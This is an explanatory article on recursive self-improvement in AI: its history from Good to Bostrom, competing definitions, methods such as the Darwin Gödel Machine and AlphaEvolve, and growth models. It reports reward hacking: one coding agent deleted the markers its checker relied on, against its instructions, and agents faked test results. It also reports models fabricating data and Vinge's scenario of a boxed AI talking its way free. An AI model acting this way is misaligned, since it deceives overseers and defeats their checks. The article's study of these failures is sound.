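# Self-improving AI: whether machine learning speeds itself up until machines no longer need people

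## The argument in three steps, and where it came from

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which artificial intelligence (AI) helps make better AI, which then helps make even better AI. Mathematicians and computer scientists have written about it since the middle of the twentieth century. Many of them expected it to produce machines far more capable than any person, and some expected those machines to push people aside. For decades there was little to measure, but that has changed. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark's *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company is speeding up its work by handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems.

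The British statistician I. J. Good had most of the argument in a few lines by 1959. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote that a good enough machine could design a better one, that an "explosion" would clearly follow, and that people would then no longer need to work. The result might be a utopia or "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the matter, so the important thing was to "give them the aim of serving human beings". Good left open how the machines would treat people. The pessimistic form of the argument settles that point against us, and it then consists of three claims:

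1. AI that improves AI makes progress speed up.
2. The speed-up ends in machines that need no human labour.
3. Such machines would treat human interests as irrelevant.

Any of these can be true while the next is false. For example, a company's AI might improve AI by rewriting the low-level code that runs on its chips. But if the code already gets half of the possible speed out of the chips, a perfect rewrite doubles its speed, and further rewriting can't make it any faster. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use this case in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* to show how progress can spurt and then stall.

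Even if the speed-up is real and lasting, and AI research races ahead with no people involved, data centres will still need physical upkeep. When a cooling pump fails, somebody has to make and fit a new one, and better software alone does not do that. Independence from human labour requires self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems that, together with their chips, power and robots, could keep running and multiplying if every human died.

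Machines that no longer needed people could still serve them. Suppose a robot colony mines its own ore, makes its own chips and does its own repairs. If its builders had managed to give it Good's aim of serving human beings, it could go on sending people food and medicine indefinitely, even though its own supplies wouldn't depend on doing so.

The later claims could also be true without the earlier ones. Robotics could advance slowly for two centuries, without accelerating, and still produce factories that need no people. A system could also disregard human interests while still depending on people for all its electricity. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes a similar point about extinction scenarios, where evidence for one step "does not automatically support the entire pathway". A record score on a programming test is evidence about how fast AI research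 might go, but not about whether machines could run mines without people or what motives they would have.

### Learning, training and capability

Good (1959) gave a definition of learning that still works: something learns if it uses experience to change its procedure for pursuing an aim, in a way that tends to improve the procedure. The method of making those changes is also a procedure, which Good called "type II", and Good noticed that experience can improve it too. For example, a chess player who studies lost games and plays better afterwards has learned. If the player then discovers that an hour on endgames teaches more than an hour on openings, they have improved how they learn and can learn more from every later hour of study.

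A present-day AI model is a very large collection of numbers that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The model learns through training, which adjusts those numbers automatically. A language model starts with random numbers. The training program gives it a stretch of text, has it predict the next word, and adjusts the numbers slightly to improve the prediction. The program repeats this an enormous number of times. Later stages of training reward correct answers and finished tasks. The company then usually stops adjusting the numbers and runs the finished model for its customers. Engineers call running the model inference.

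So the model learns, by Good's definition. But people wrote the training program, picked the data and decided what to reward. Together these make up the type II procedure, which AI researchers work to improve. The old argument is about what happens when machines take over that work.

A model's capability depends on algorithms, compute and data. Compute is computing power, roughly the number of chips multiplied by their speed and by how long they run. Algorithms are the methods, which include the model's layout, the rule for adjusting its numbers and the recipe for the whole training run. Researchers measure progress in these methods as algorithmic efficiency, which rises when a given level of capability takes less training compute to reach. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the training compute needed to match GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, by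 a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly two and a half each year.

Efficiency and compute multiply. A company that doubles its efficiency and triples its compute can train as though it had six times the compute and the old methods. More compute can't make up for missing data, because a model can't learn medicine from texts that contain no medicine, however many chips it trains on. Cunningham and colleagues list a shortage of good data as one possible limit on capability, though they also cite work suggesting that most progress in algorithms lets models learn more from existing data.

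AI research consists of ideas, code, experiments and judgement. For example, a researcher might suspect that a model learns better if the easy texts come first. To test this idea, the researcher changes the training program, then trains several small models with the change and several without it. The researcher must then judge whether the difference is real, whether it would survive in a model a thousand times larger, and whether the question deserved a week of chip time. The experiments take a lot of compute. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used 90 percent of its research compute in 2024 on experiments and 10 percent on final training runs.

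AI helps with some of the four more than others. In the *Der Spiegel* article *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, Schlak (2026) quotes the computer scientist Zitong Yang on where people were still essential in June 2026. People chose which part of the code the AI should improve, and models were unreliable judges of their own results. An AI that cannot tell a good result from a bad one may get stuck after one pass through the loop.

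### What "exponential" leaves out

"Progress speeds up" can mean several things, and popular accounts often confuse them. The three quantities below all start at 1, and the percentages show growth over the previous year.

| Year | Steady growth (add 1) | Exponential growth (double) | Accelerating growth (multiply by 2, then 3, then 4, then 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 (+100%) | 2 (+100%) | 2 (+100%) |
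| 2 | 3 (+50%) | 4 (+100%) | 6 (+200%) |
| 3 | 4 (+33%) | 8 (+100%) | 24 (+300%) |
| 4 | 5 (+25%) | 16 (+100%) | 120 (+400%) |

People who popularize the argument call all three columns exponential, but only the middle one is, because its growth rate stays constant however large the totals become. The argument for runaway AI depends on the kind of growth in the right-hand column, where the growth rate rises. After one year nobody could tell the columns apart, so it is hard to identify a trend from a short run of data.

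The mistake of calling faster-than-exponential growth exponential goes back to the classics. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) described "an exponential runaway" in which each generation of minds creates the next "on a still-shorter time scale". Shrinking time scales mean that the growth rate rises, which makes the growth faster than exponential.

In a more extreme case, the total passes every finite number by a fixed date. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, quotes a 1996 illustration by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Suppose designers need two years to double the speed of computers, and the designers are themselves programs running on those computers. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three months. The whole endless series of doublings takes four years. Physics would stop this somewhere,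 as Chalmers says, but the limit could lie far above human level. The growth in the right-hand column of the table is less extreme, because its rate rises forever but the total is finite in every year.

Cunningham and colleagues define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that AI systems can maintain without growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs. This excludes acceleration that comes from a company hiring faster and buying more chips, which isn't evidence that AI is speeding up its own development. In their model, a self-sustaining acceleration requires that a one percent gain in algorithmic efficiency raise the pace of further gains by more than one percent.

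### From Turing to Bostrom

The worry that machines might replace people is older than the computer. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline of early texts, starts with Samuel Butler, who predicted in 1863 that machines would one day hold "the real supremacy over the world".

Alan Turing brought the idea into the computer age. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a 1951 talk for a BBC radio discussion programme made in Manchester, he considered how machines might learn from experience. In the lines that lukeprog reproduces, he thought that once machine thinking had started "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that at some stage people should expect the machines to take control. He did not describe a machine that designs its successor. John von Neumann had come near to that in 1949, when he suggested that an automaton below a certain complexity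 can build only simpler automata, while one above it could build others "more complex and of higher potentialities than itself".

Good made machine design the central step. In Good (1962), which followed the 1959 lecture, people educate a machine, teach it how it works and ask it for a larger and more economical design. Good expected "an explosive development in science" at that stage. The best-known version is in Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one "that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of these activities, so an ultraintelligent machine "could design even better machines". Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion,'" which would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine is therefore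 "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The first half of this argument is sound, since a machine that beats every person at every intellectual task also beats them at designing machines. But "unquestionably" is wrong, because the premises establish only that the machine can design a better one, not how much better or how long the work takes. The first machine might design a successor 10 percent better than itself, which then designs one 5 percent better, followed by one 2.5 percent better, and so on. Every machine would improve on the last, as Good requires, but none would ever be more than about 21 percent better than the first. Cunningham and colleagues object on the same grounds, arguing that an explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find or if the feedback has to wait for something in short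 supply.

Good came closest to answering this objection in a remark about cost. He thought it "fairly probable" that if engineers could build a machine with ordinary human intellect, they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. He presented this as a guess that intelligence would rise steeply with spending.

It is easy to forget that Good opens the paper by declaring that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and only briefly raises "the opposite possibility", that the human race becomes redundant. People also tend to leave out his proviso about docility, and Chalmers ends the quotation just before it. Good thought it more likely than not that the machine would be built in the twentieth century, but it was not.

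Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, repeated Good's proviso and argued against it. Vinge wrote that a machine of the kind Good described would not be humankind's tool, "any more than humans are the tools of rabbits or ...". Vinge also argued that locking it up would not work, because a mind that ran a million times faster than its jailers would have years of its own time to think up helpful-sounding advice that set it free. Vinge named the event the Singularity, for a point past which existing models of the world stop working, and said it would be surprising if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. Vinge's account of how the prediction could fail is less often remembered. In it, hardware progress levels off because nobody can automate the increasingly complex design work behind it.

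Cunningham and colleagues trace the popularity of the phrase "recursive self-improvement", and plausibly its origin, to Yudkowsky's writings of 2001 and 2008. Good described a machine that designs another machine, whereas Yudkowsky's "seed AI" is a program built to understand and modify itself. The 2001 text, *Creating Friendly AI*, asked how to give such a program goals that stay benevolent while it rewrites itself. The 2008 text compared the process to the first nuclear reactor, in which a chain reaction dies away if each fission sets off slightly less than one more on average and grows if it sets off slightly more than one. If self-improvement works this way, a small difference in the strength of the feedback determines whether the explosion that Good thought would "unquestionably" follow happens at all. Yudkowsky also spent part of 2008 debating the likely speed of the process with the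 economist Robin Hanson, and their exchanges were published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), where "foom" is the sound of a sudden take-off. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, also from 2013, Yudkowsky restated Good's argument in terms of growth rates, asking how much extra intelligence a system gains when it applies a given amount of intelligence to improving itself.

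The philosopher David Chalmers wrote the argument out as three premises. First, there will be AI at human level. Second, if there is, there will soon be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human (AI+). Third, if there is AI+, there will soon be AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse (AI++). By "soon" Chalmers meant within decades. Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", meaning anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to make more intelligent ones, such as a war, a ban or lack of interest. Chalmers also distinguished an intelligence explosion, in which each generation is more intelligent, from a speed explosion, in which each generation only thinks faster, and held that either could happen without the other. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff had set out the idea of a speed explosion in 1985.

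The argument depends mostly on the last premise, which rests on an assumption that Chalmers named the proportionality thesis. It says that increases in intelligence "always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems" (quoted in Cunningham, 2026, *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*). This assumption fails in the series that stops at 21 percent. Chalmers thought it was perhaps the most promising place to resist the argument, and two years later he was mildly disappointed that none of the 27 authors who had commented on his paper focused on it.

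Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought these ideas to a much larger public. Its account of the explosion stays close to Good and Yudkowsky. An early AI designs an improved version of itself, the improved version does the same, and the process may continue to radical superintelligence. Bostrom developed the reasoning about goals much further. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so nobody can count on a very intelligent machine being kind. Goertzel (2015), in an essay that shares the book's main title, summarizes its practical message as a case for heavy regulation of advanced AI, perhaps even for restricting the work to a small group of government-approved researchers.

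### What people now mean by "recursive self-improvement"

People have discussed self-improving AI for sixty years without agreeing on a vocabulary. Cunningham compared definitions from Good onwards and found that most of the terms were used only by the author who coined them. "Recursive self-improvement" (RSI) is one of the few that caught on, but people use it to mean different things.

Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham compare definitions of recursive self-improvement in a note for METR, an organisation that tests what advanced AI systems can do. All the definitions involve some feedback from what models can do to how fast models improve. Elon Musk and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy count any such feedback. Nathan Lambert, another researcher, reserves the term for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Favaro and Clark, in their Anthropic report, use it to mean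 an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with no human help, and they write that "we are not there yet".

The same facts can meet one of these definitions and fail another. If a laboratory's engineers finished their experiments a third sooner because an AI wrote the code, Musk and Karpathy could say that recursive self-improvement had begun, while Favaro and Clark would say that it had not. If a laboratory had no human researchers left but each discovery took longer than the one before, it would meet Favaro and Clark's condition but not Lambert's. Clark has used the term both ways, and in a June 2026 newsletter distinguished a "maximalist" version, in which an AI designs its own successor, from a "prosaic" one, a compounding speed-up in AI companies' productivity.

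The technical literature has the same problem. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and complained that labels such as "self-refine", "self-play" and "self-evolve" lump together "fundamentally different ambitions". A model that revises its own draft answer and a system that carries out AI research can both be called self-improving. Even "intelligence explosion" has more than one meaning. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) used it for a chain of events that leads "fairly rapidly" from human-level AI to systems far beyond humanity as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues use it in a much stricter sense, for capabilities that reach infinity in finite time.

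Whitfill and Cunningham decided not to use RSI as a technical term. METR wants to forecast how capable AI will become, and a yes-or-no label doesn't help much with that when the answer depends on who is using the label. They ask instead how strong the feedback is, and whether it is strong enough to keep AI progress accelerating after the numbers of researchers and chips stop growing.

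## How a learning system can improve itself

How strong the feedback is depends partly on what a system can change. To improve itself, a system has to make a lasting change to itself. A model that revises a draft essay doesn't do this, because it starts the next essay unchanged. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides lasting changes into those that adjust the numbers inside the model and those that alter the scaffold, which is the ordinary software around the model that supplies its instructions, memory and tools. A model whose scaffold lets it work on a task over many steps is called an agent.

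A self-improving system also needs a way to judge whether a change is an improvement, and models do this badly when they rely only on their own opinion. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment called the Mirror Loop, in which models from three companies criticized and revised their own work ten times. The amount of new content in each revision fell by 55 percent, and the models were eventually just rewording what they had already written. A single outside check in the third round led them to add more new content again.

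### Playing against itself

AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind announced in 2017, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. For each position, its neural network produced a list of promising moves and an estimate of who would win. A search program used these to look ahead, and the move it chose was usually better than the network's first choice. Training then adjusted the network to predict the moves chosen by the search and the actual winner of the game. The improved network made later searches more accurate, which gave it better moves to learn from.

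The rules of the game supply the evaluation by determining who won. Each round uses the improved network, so the opponent gets stronger and the games never become too easy. But AlphaZero could not change its search program or training rule, which people had written, and nothing it learned about chess would have helped it write better ones.

Researchers have since tried self-play with language models. In a system called R-Zero, one copy of a model sets problems near the limit of what another copy can solve, and both learn without any human-written tasks. Chen and colleagues find that self-play works very well when a program can check the answers, as in formal mathematics. But the problem-setter may keep producing a narrow range of problems that earn it a reward, leaving the solver with little more to learn.

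### Training on its own answers

A language model can also write its own training data. In a method called STaR, the model attempts a set of problems and writes out its reasoning. A program discards the attempts with wrong final answers, and training adjusts the model to produce more reasoning like the rest. If a model solves 400 of 1,000 maths problems, it might solve 480 after training on those 400 solutions, which gives it more examples for the next round, including some harder ones.

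Only the final answer is checked against the answer key. If a model makes two mistakes that cancel out, its bad reasoning goes into the training data along with the good reasoning. Problems the model never solves add nothing to the data, which is one reason researchers are asking whether such training gives a model new abilities or mostly draws out ones it already had.

A model that trains on its own output without a filter gets worse. The best-known evidence is a paper in *Nature* by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues. As Chen and colleagues summarize it, models that train repeatedly on their own output lose the rare cases in the data and then degenerate. Researchers call this model collapse. Suppose that one word in every hundred of the original text comes from a rare dialect, and that a model that has learned this perfectly writes a hundred words. There is a 37 percent chance that none of them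 is a dialect word. If so, a successor that trains only on those hundred words will never use the dialect, and neither will any later model in the chain. The same can happen with real training sets, which are far larger, because they also contain much rarer things.

A filter helps only if it is good. When the same model writes the answers and grades them, it tends to give the highest rewards to mistakes it is confident about, so training reinforces them. Even a correct filter doesn't guarantee steady progress. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which models learned to write code and real tests checked the results. The success rate climbed and then collapsed within a single run, sometimes to nearly zero.

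Developers can train a model on a mix of its own output and outside information, such as human text, test results or real-world measurements. Theory suggests that this training loop decays if the share of outside information shrinks towards zero, but Chen and colleagues found no work that establishes how small the share can safely be.

### Changing code only after a proof

Training changes a model but not the training procedure, which people wrote. Computer scientists have long wanted programs that could rewrite the procedure too. In the early 1980s Douglas Lenat built EURISKO, a program that could modify its own rules of thumb for solving problems. It worked, but Ren and colleagues note that much of its success depended on the user, who interpreted the results and removed unproductive rules.

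In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber, a co-author of that survey, proposed a way to do without the human judge. His Gödel machine is a design for a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that looks for rewrites. It makes a change only after finding a mathematical proof that the change will increase its expected utility, a measure of how well it can expect to achieve its goal. Every improvement can carry over to the next round, including a better method of searching for proofs. The machine is named after Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how formal statements can refer to themselves.

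The difficulty is finding the proofs. One can prove that a new sorting routine gives the same results as the old one in fewer steps. It is much harder to prove that an agent will fix more bugs with a new tool for running tests, because that depends on how the tool affects the behaviour of a model with billions of numbers in it. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar example and points out that a tool that helps in one set-up may confuse the agent in another. It concludes that such proofs are impossible in practice without restrictive assumptions about the system. A Gödel machine that can't find a proof leaves its code alone, so a realistic one would be very safe from bad changes but would hardly ever improve.

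### The Darwin Gödel Machine, round by round

Zhang and colleagues replaced the proof with a test. Their Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one simple coding agent, which runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model Anthropic released in 2024. The agent has one tool that runs commands and another that shows a file or overwrites it completely. It can rewrite its own tools, instructions and working methods, but the model stays the same. The test is SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from open-source Python projects, and the starting agent solves 20.0 percent of the problems.

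Each round begins with the choice of a parent from an archive of working agents. In the first round the archive contains only the starting agent. Later, the program picks parents at random, giving each agent this weight:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + children)

Here "score" is the share of tasks the agent solved, and "children" is the number of working agents descended directly from it. The first factor favours agents with high scores, and the second favours agents with few children. Suppose the archive holds an agent with a score of 50 percent and four children, another with 40 percent and none, and the starting agent with 20 percent and three. Their chances of selection are about 26, 71 and 3 percent. The second-best agent is the most likely parent because it has no children yet.

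Next, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the record of a task that the parent failed. It suggests one general improvement, written as a request to a programmer. The parent then makes the change, which produces a new agent. One change swapped a command that overwrote whole files for one that replaces a single passage and returns an error if the passage is missing or occurs more than once. Many later improvements built on that version of the agent.

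The new agent then attempts ten SWE-bench tasks, mainly to check that it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more. An agent that solves over 40 percent of these 60 tasks and ranks among the top two so far goes on to another 140. Testing an agent on 60 tasks costs about $350, so it makes sense to run the last 140 only on good candidates.

Finally, the program adds the new agent to the archive if its code runs and it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. About half of the new agents met this standard. Keeping lower-scoring agents was useful, because the best agent's line of descent includes two agents, from rounds 4 and 56, that scored lower than their parents.

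After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0 percent of the tasks, about as many as the best open-source agent whose results the SWE-bench team had reproduced. The run took two weeks and cost about $22,000. Zhang and colleagues also ran the method on Polyglot, a test that covers several programming languages, and the score on the full test rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. They then removed parts of the method one at a time to find out which mattered. The Polyglot figures in the table come from a sample of 50 tasks.

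| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot sample |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full method | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Only the newest working agent survives | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive mattered most. Without it, one bad change damaged the agent that had to make the next one, and the score barely moved.

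Some of the gains also carried over to other models. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 59.5 percent of the tasks when Zhang and colleagues ran it in the best SWE-bench agent, compared with 19.0 percent in the original scaffold. But the best Polyglot agent, run with two other models, beat the starting agent by little more than one percentage point, which is weak support for the researchers' view that the improvements are general.

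The Darwin Gödel Machine cannot train a new model or change the rules that decide which agents become parents and which are kept. Zhang and colleagues say it could in principle do both, since both are done in code, but would need much more computing. They leave open whether a longer run would have brought further gains.

### Searching for better programs

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses a similar loop to improve programs other than itself, including some that Google uses to build AI. A person first supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores the result (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). AlphaEvolve then picks an earlier program from its database and gives it to a Gemini model, along with other past attempts and their scores. The model proposes an edit, and AlphaEvolve applies it, scores the new program, and stores both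 the program and its score. The database is kept from round to round, so a late success may depend on dozens of earlier edits.

One of the problems was how to assign jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine can run out of memory while its processors are still half idle, which wastes the idle capacity. AlphaEvolve found a formula a few lines long for ranking machines by how well a job fits. In a simulator, the formula did better than the existing rule, including on recent workloads not used in the search, and Google then introduced it throughout its data centres. It recovers, on average, 0.7 percent of Google's computing resources. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the announcement that accompanied the paper, says the formula had been in use for more than a year.

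AlphaEvolve also improved a kernel, a low-level routine that runs on the chips, used to multiply large tables of numbers during Gemini's training. It found a better way to divide the tables into pieces, which made the kernel 23 percent faster on average and reduced Gemini's total training time by 1 percent. The kernel must therefore have taken up only about a twentieth of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would save only about 5 percent. AlphaEvolve also sped up a routine for running a finished model by 32 percent and simplified a circuit in one of Google's AI chips, though the usual design software found the same simplification independently.

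With the kernel, a Gemini model helped make training Gemini models cheaper, which is the kind of loop that the old argument describes. But the effect was small. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithms improve by a factor of two and a half each year, and at that rate a 1 percent saving equals about four days of normal progress. Novikov and colleagues call the gains "moderate" and say that improvements take months to feed back into the next version of AlphaEvolve. They did find that AlphaEvolve works better with a stronger model inside it, so a gain in Gemini can also help AlphaEvolve.

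The human labour saved may matter more than the 1 percent, because Google's engineers could spend that time on other work. The paper says that AlphaEvolve cut kernel optimization from several months to days, while the announcement says from weeks to days.

AlphaEvolve works only on problems where a program can score the answer. That includes much of computing and mathematics, but excludes research that depends on experiments people must do by hand.

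### Running the whole research cycle

In AlphaEvolve, a person picks the problem and writes the test. Some newer agents do more of the research themselves, from choosing an idea to judging the result.

A simple example is autoresearch, a program by Andrej Karpathy. An agent changes the code that trains a small language model, trains it for a few minutes, and keeps the change if the model predicts text better. According to the 2026 blog post *Recursive Self-Improvement*, the agent ran about 700 experiments and found about 20 changes that still helped in a larger test. Together they cut the time needed to train a model as good as GPT-2 by 11 percent, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. A person might have found the same changes, but few people have the patience to try 700.

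Chen and colleagues report that A-Evolve-Training ran the later stages of training for a model with 30 billion adjustable numbers, over several weeks and without human help. In each of four rounds, it proposed changes to the data and the training recipe, started the training runs, read the results and decided what to keep. The final model scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard where the best human entry scored 0.87, and came eighth out of roughly 4,000. Partway through, the system detected that its internal score kept rising while the outside score did not, and began to treat a high internal score as a bad sign. Chen and colleagues say it comes closer than any other published system to developing AI models from end to end, but people had set its goal and the range of changes it could try.

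Research that produces an argument is harder to judge than research that produces a score. An earlier system, The AI Scientist, can produce a complete machine-learning paper for about $15, including an automated review. In a later test, ResearchArena, the best agent's papers scored as well as the average human submission to a leading conference when automated reviewers saw only the text. Reviewers that also examined the code and data rated them lower. In another test, seven models were given research tasks that lacked essential data. All seven made up data instead of reporting that the task was impossible, and only some disclosed it. A system that learned from its own research papers would have to filter out results like these, and a reviewer that reads only the text can't reliably do that.

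### The limits of a fixed test

Nearly all of these loops depend on a test that the system cannot change. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) examined 45 self-improving systems and found that 69 percent worked towards a target that a machine can check, such as software tests, an answer key or a number to maximize. The improvements are real, but the paper calls the evidence for them "benchmark-bound". A system tested on repairing Python code gets better at repairing Python code, and researchers have to check separately whether it has improved at anything else.

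The system may also find a way to raise its score without doing what the test is meant to measure. This happened when Zhang and colleagues set up a new run of the Darwin Gödel Machine to fix a problem with their coding agents, which sometimes invented results for tests they hadn't run. A checking program looked for special markers, which the agent's software inserted whenever it really used a tool. If the markers turned up in the model's own text, the model had faked the tool use. One agent reached a perfect score of 2.0 after two changes. It had removed the code that inserted the markers, although its instructions said to leave them alone, so the checking program had nothing to find. A more honest agent scored 1.67. The researchers had hidden the checking program from the agents, and they say this kind of cheating was more common when the program wasn't hidden.

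How far a self-improvement loop can safely run depends on how hard its test is to fool. Chen and colleagues rank proof checkers as the most reliable test, since they never accept a false proof. Software tests come next, because code can pass them and still be wrong, followed by models that grade other models. A model's confidence in its own answer is the least reliable. Chen and colleagues also report that, across the papers they surveyed, the systems with the strongest demonstrated improvement tend to use the more reliable tests, though they describe this as a general impression and not a measured law.

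A fixed test can be hard enough to allow very large achievements, provided that it can detect them. The rules of proof are fixed, and mathematicians are still proving new theorems. In September 2026, about 10,000 OpenAI agents spent 88 hours proving that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time under a smooth outside force, and the proof came with a version that a computer can check. But a proof checker can't be used to test whether an AI model gives good medical advice or whether a research question is worth a year's work.

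Some researchers have tried to let the test improve along with the system. In the Red Queen Gödel Machine, the agents and the means of evaluating them evolve together. This could keep the test demanding, but it also gives the system a way to make the test easier. *Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that a system should not count as recursive until it can raise its own standard without gaining the power to cheat, and that no public system can do this yet. That seems too strict, because an AI system that kept finding faster ways to train models would be improving AI even if people always measured training time the same way.

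### Getting better at improving

A system can get better at a task without getting better at making improvements. Suppose an agent spends $1,000 on computing to make a program 10 percent faster, and its successor then makes the program another 10 percent faster. If the second improvement is as difficult as the first but costs only $700, the successor is better at making improvements. If it costs $2,000, the program still gets faster, but at twice the cost of the first improvement.

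Peter Sunehag of Google DeepMind builds a definition on this difference. In *From Grind to Grasp*, Sunehag (2026) counts a process as recursive self-improvement only if each system helps to make a successor that can achieve a comparable further improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources, and this continues from one system to the next. Progress can speed up without recursive self-improvement. In the example, a company could run ten times as many agents and get faster programs sooner, even though each gain took twice as much computing as the one before. The OpenAI proof used about 130 billion tokens (pieces of words) of model output. On Sunehag's account, this success is little evidence of whether the next comparable proof will take less work.

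The Darwin Gödel Machine provides some of the best evidence on this point, because Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent made every change. That version reached 39.0 percent on SWE-bench, so 19 of the 30 points gained by the full method did not require an agent that was getting better at modifying agents. The remaining 11 points are a rough estimate of what self-improvement added. More directly, 51.3 percent of new agents in the full method could still edit code, compared with 32.5 percent when the original agent made every change, so the improved agents produced broken agents less often.

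I would not put much weight on the 11 points alone.

The version with a fixed modifier cost about $10,000, and the full method cost more than twice as much. Zhang and colleagues report repeat runs only for Polyglot. The version that always chose the best agent as the parent also let agents modify themselves, but it reached only 39.7 percent. Self-modification seems to have helped mainly when combined with a broad search, which people had designed.

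Later systems can change more of the process. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes a line of work from the Gödel machine, which requires proof, through the Darwin Gödel Machine, which relies on test results, to Hyperagents, which can also edit its own editing procedure. Hyperagents has produced gains in more than one field, and some of its changes, such as better ways to store memories, helped in later runs and on other tasks. This is closer to what Sunehag asks for, although code that the system cannot change still does the scoring.

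Other results from 2026 are less encouraging. Agents can write procedures to make their later tasks easier. Chen and colleagues report that on a test called SkillsBench, procedures written by people raised the success rate by 16.2 percentage points, while those written by models made no measurable difference. They also cite a study of industrial training in which models kept what they had learned from one training campaign to the next, but the process produced no knowledge about how to run the next campaign better. Nearly all the papers they survey concern improvement against a fixed outside standard.

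Rapid progress doesn't prove that AI improvement has become self-amplifying, since it may come from extra chips and staff. Burtsev (2026) points out in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* that self-amplifying feedback may be hard to notice when it first begins, so slow progress doesn't rule it out. Present tests measure how well AI systems do research tasks, but according to Burtsev, they do not yet show how much an improvement in that ability speeds up later AI development. Researchers could measure this directly by giving successive versions of a system the same improvement task, starting point and budget, and comparing how far each version gets.

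## When improvement speeds up and when it fades

A system that improves itself gets better at research, but the remaining improvements are usually harder than the ones already made. Progress speeds up only if research ability grows faster than the difficulty.

Eth and Davidson (2025) give a simple example in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report from the research organisation Forethought. A fixed set of chips runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough ideas to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress fades even though the number of researchers keeps doubling.

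If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, progress speeds up. The two researchers need three papers, which takes them a month and a half, and the next four need four and a half papers, which takes just over a month. Progress speeds up when the number of papers needed grows more slowly than the number of researchers, which doubles each time, and slows down when it grows faster.

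### The condition for acceleration

The economist Charles Jones published a formula for this in 1995, as part of a model of economic growth. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, survey the ways of fitting it to data. Without its constant, the formula is:

dA/dt = R^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, R is research effort, and dA/dt is the speed at which efficiency rises. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make it only 1.4 times as fast, perhaps because they duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly improvements get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A makes its effect easier to see:

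growth rate of A = R^λ / A^β

If β is 1 and the number of human researchers stays the same, they add the same amount of efficiency every year. The percentage growth rate therefore halves each time efficiency doubles.

Now let AI do all the research on a fixed number of chips. When efficiency doubles, the chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R grows in proportion to A. Putting A in place of R gives:

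growth rate of A = A^λ / A^β = A^(λ−β)

If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises as A rises, and progress accelerates. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls. If the two are equal, growth is exponential. The ratio λ/β is the return to research, often written r. When β is positive, progress accelerates only if r is greater than 1.

Under the formula, each time A doubles, its growth rate is multiplied by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. The table shows the doubling times in months if β is 1 and the first doubling takes six months.

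| Doubling | λ = 0.8 | λ = 1 | λ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 2nd | 6.9 | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| 3rd | 7.9 | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| 5th | 10.4 | 6.0 | 3.4 |
| 10th | 20.9 | 6.0 | 1.7 |
| First ten together | 121 | 60 | 35 |

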